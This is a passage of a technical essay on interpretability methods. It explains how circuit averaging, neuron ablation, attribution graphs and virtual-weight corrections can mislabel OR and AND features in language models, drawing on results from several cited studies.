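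A label from the wrong set of examples can also make a correct circuit look absurd. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how a small language model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One feature involved fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Someone who labelled it from its top examples would see a "synergy" feature promoting "basketball". The paper grouped it with other Michael Jordan features because that was its role on this prompt.

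### Two tasks in one circuit

Averaging can also merge whole mechanisms. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing prompts from two tasks in equal parts and searching for a single circuit. In one mixture, Llama 3.1 8B had either to add two numbers or to recall which object was in a given box. They kept the 5% of edges with the highest average attribution and measured how much of the full model's performance those edges recovered:

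| Prompts used to find the circuit | Performance recovered on addition | Performance recovered on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit does worse than if every edge were corrupted. Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, so the two mechanisms differ. But the pooled circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone, so you can't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. Of its edges, 55% are shared with only the boxes circuit, 15% with only the addition circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

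This resembles the mistake about fur and mazes on a larger scale. But it doesn't show that any unit inside the circuit is an OR feature, because the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and a layer can contain separate neurons for addition and for boxes.

### Removing one behaviour and harming another

Zeroing the unit that responds to either dogs or mazes suppresses the "dog" response when the input is a dog and the "maze" response when the input is a maze. A researcher who had labelled the unit "shaggy dogs" would expect only the first effect.

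Something similar happens with words that have two senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares neurons that respond differently to a word's two senses with neurons that don't. It reports that, for "match", removing neurons that don't distinguish the senses damaged both equally, while removing neurons that favoured one sense was 5.5 times as selective. Across 53 words in GPT-2, removing the selective neurons raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.55 on sentences with the intended sense and lowered it by 0.10 on the others. But a neuron that responds to both senses of "match" may simply detect the word, which is one rule.

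If a unit's rules drive it at different strengths, a researcher could try to remove only the activations that belong to one of them. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this on text classification. For each class, such as sports news, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation on texts in that class. They then chose the neurons most active on the class, 50% of those in one layer of GPT-2 and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. In one condition they set these neurons to zero on every text. In the other they did so only when a neuron's activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the class. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

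| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, four news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, 14 kinds of article | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, four news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, 14 kinds of article | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

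Masking a range removed the target class almost as well as masking whole neurons, and did less harm to the other classes. But on the news topics, it reduced GPT-2's confidence in the other classes more. Range masking also did less damage to Llama's general language ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to about 8 with range masking, and to about 12 with whole-neuron masking.

The harm to Llama's other classes was still severe, perhaps because the ranges overlap. Suppose a neuron's activations for two classes have the same bell-shaped spread, with means one standard deviation apart. A range extending 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the first mean also covers 93% of the second class's activations.

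The experiment shows that removing shared neurons causes collateral damage, but it provides little evidence about the neurons' logical form. The classes are topics of whole texts, and a neuron can have a different range for each topic without having separate rules for them. For example, a neuron that tracks how often a text mentions money would be more active on business news than on sports news. Ranges also can't distinguish rules that activate a unit equally strongly, such as those for dogs and mazes in the example above.

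### Reading "Nobel Peace" as two triggers

The opposite mistake begins with a unit that needs two conditions. Suppose a researcher sees equal credit going to "Nobel" and "Peace" and concludes that each word triggers the unit by itself. The unit actually computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the researcher's predictions go wrong:

| Situation | Prediction with two separate triggers | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
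| "Peace Corps" | 1 | 0 |
| "Nobel Peace", with the "Nobel" input switched off | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral text, with the "Peace" input set to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral text, with the "Peace" input set to 3 | 3 | 2 |

If the unit promotes "Prize", the researcher will expect the model to make "Prize" more likely after "Peace Corps". They will think that they must switch off both inputs to stop the unit from firing on "Nobel Peace", when switching off either one is enough. They will also expect steering "Peace" alone to work, and in the last row it seems to, because an input of 3 overcomes the bias by itself. A test with unnaturally strong steering can therefore hide the unit's need for both inputs.

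A researcher may also leave a condition out of the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues give a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Their method freezes attention, so their graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". A reader who saw only the graph would have no reason to expect a different answer if the last word were "Uncle".

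Ameisen and colleagues also describe a mistake of their own, made while tracing how the same model calculates 36 + 59. The model computes the rough size of the answer and its last digit along separate paths. The last-digit path includes a feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Working from examples of text, they at first mistook a feature of this kind for a detector of any sum ending in 5. Ten of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits have such a sum, but a feature for "6 and 9" responds to at most two of them, (6, 9) and (9, 6).

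The wrong label would have given the circuit a step that no single feature can perform. A feature that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough can't respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The same problem arises with "Nobel Angeles" and "Los Peace". The model therefore needs features for particular pairs of digits before it can have a feature for their sum.

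Interventions partly supported the AND reading. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the "6 and 9" features weakened too, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed correct because it comes from the other path. Suppressing the 9 instead gave 91. Doubling the remaining digit would explain the 8 in the first answer, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 1 in the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Knowing that the feature needs both digits lets a researcher predict that the last digit will be wrong, but not which digit will replace it.

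Addition is unusual because researchers can check a label against every case. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which amounts to a complete truth table. Researchers have no such table for a feature that seems to detect harmful requests.

### How consistent and specific circuits are

If many units were ORs with rules that served different tasks, removing the circuit for one task should damage the others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this damage for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes they had kept on at least half of its prompts. They ran the analysis once with attention heads and whole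 MLP blocks as nodes, and once with individual neurons:

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one prompt's nodes that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

So circuits made of large components are consistent but not specific, and the reverse is true of circuits made of neurons. A second attribution method gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points in the last row.

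These results are only indirect evidence about ANDs and ORs. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so it can serve every task without any of its neurons being a union. The neuron circuits look safer to remove, but Li and Subramani could detect damage only to the six tasks they tested. The dog-and-maze neuron would seem specific to dogs if none of the tasks involved mazes.

Different prompts using different rules could explain the low consistency of neurons, but so could interchangeable neurons or noise in the attribution scores. The scores seem to depend heavily on the method. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Under the first method, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

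### Graphs of one prompt at a time

Attribution graphs avoid the pooling problem by describing a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. Each edge is an attribution, which is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight. For a picture of a dog, the graph would run from fur to the dog-and-maze unit to "dog". The maze unit is inactive, so neither it nor the path from fur to "maze" appears in the graph.

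But as with patching, one prompt usually shows only one rule. Even a hundred graphs made from dog pictures would not reveal that the unit also responds to walls.

The graph also omits the snout detector's effect on the maze unit, because by default it includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining every feature active on at least one prompt of each pair.

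Another option is to compare graphs from many prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, with 100 prompts for each. The features that best predicted a concept appeared in its graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the outer parts of the graphs varied. The shared core suggests a common mechanism, but a rule that applies to only two or three of the prompts would be in the parts that vary, where a researcher could easily mistake it for noise.

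### Weights that hold for every prompt

A description that covered all prompts would show every rule at once. Ameisen and colleagues tried to build one from virtual weights. A virtual weight measures how well the direction one feature writes lines up with the direction a later feature reads, and it is the same on every prompt.

Millions of features share the same limited space, so nearly all of them are connected to each other to some degree. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say that avoiding such weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

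One correction is to count a connection only to the extent that its two ends are active together. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = virtual weight × (average of source × target) / (average of target)

This made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret. But the correction has a weakness, which we can see by applying it to the example with equal numbers of dogs and mazes:

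| Connection | Weight | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fur → unit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unit → maze | 1 | 1 |
| Snout → maze | −2 | 0 |

The corrected circuit keeps the useless path from fur to "maze", because fur and the unit are active together on dogs, and the unit and "maze" are active together on mazes. It drops the snout detector's connection, which makes that path harmless, because the detector never fires at the same time as the unit it inhibits. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their correction handles inhibition badly. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) add in *Circuit Insights* that the correction depends on the choice of dataset. With nine dogs for every maze, for example, the value for fur would be 0.9 instead of 0.5.

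In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a trained one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The strongest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Contributions from other paths nearly always outweighed it, and whenever it affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

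Turner and colleagues then removed the virtual weights that least affected the model's output. Removing 70% of the weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But they had started with 331 million, and nearly half of those they sampled were helpful on average. Tens of millions would remain for a researcher to interpret, in a model far smaller than any in practical use.

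Restricting the analysis to one subject works better. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. This approach doesn't show what those features do outside arithmetic.

### What the remedies fix

PURE splits a unit into virtual neurons, one for each cause of its firing, which removes the false path from the averages. If the dog-and-maze unit is split into a dog part and a maze part, the dog part is never linked to "maze", because it is off whenever the maze unit fires. But the network itself still has a single unit for both, and zeroing it removes both behaviours. To remove only one, a researcher would have to check what caused the unit to fire each time.

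Splitting a feature also tends to produce too many groups. Golimblevskaia and colleagues grouped a transcoder feature's firings by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to them, and let the algorithm choose the number of groups. In Gemma 2 2B, they found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. They think some of the groups are parts of a larger circuit rather than separate circuits, so these averages probably overstate the number of rules.

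Rai and colleagues apply the same idea to prompts, grouping them by their attributions before searching for circuits. They tried this on the seven pairs of task variants where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. In four pairs, the groups produced circuits that clearly specialised in different variants, while random grouping did this in two. For pairs with subtler differences, grouping by attribution was not consistently better than chance.

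A wider dictionary (an SAE or transcoder with more latents) may have separate latents for dogs and mazes, but it may also split things that belong together. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries seemed to make the features even narrower. To deal with this, the researchers group related features by hand, which in effect recreates an OR.

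Narrow latents also change what ablation shows. Ablating a union removes too much, while ablating one of several latents for the same concept may have almost no effect, because the others still carry it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas of AI assistants, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to depend on it. The paper therefore strengthens features instead of removing them. This avoids the problem of redundancy, but it can make one condition look sufficient when it isn't, as with the "Peace" input set to 3. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

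The easiest remedy is a label that lists the rules, such as "dog fur, or the walls of a maze". This doesn't change the network, but readers can see from the label that fur and mazes may be unrelated, and that ablating the unit will affect both. For an AND feature, the label should include every condition, as in "'Peace' straight after 'Nobel'". It makes sense to start with dominant latents because they contribute to so many inputs.

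A list can still be the wrong description if its entries share an unnoticed cause. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B whose firings fell into several groups with no obvious common theme. When they kept only the words that had contributed through attention, they found that across the groups the feature was responding to things the text had already mentioned or pointed to with words such as "the", "this" or "former". A list of the groups' topics would therefore have described one rule as several.
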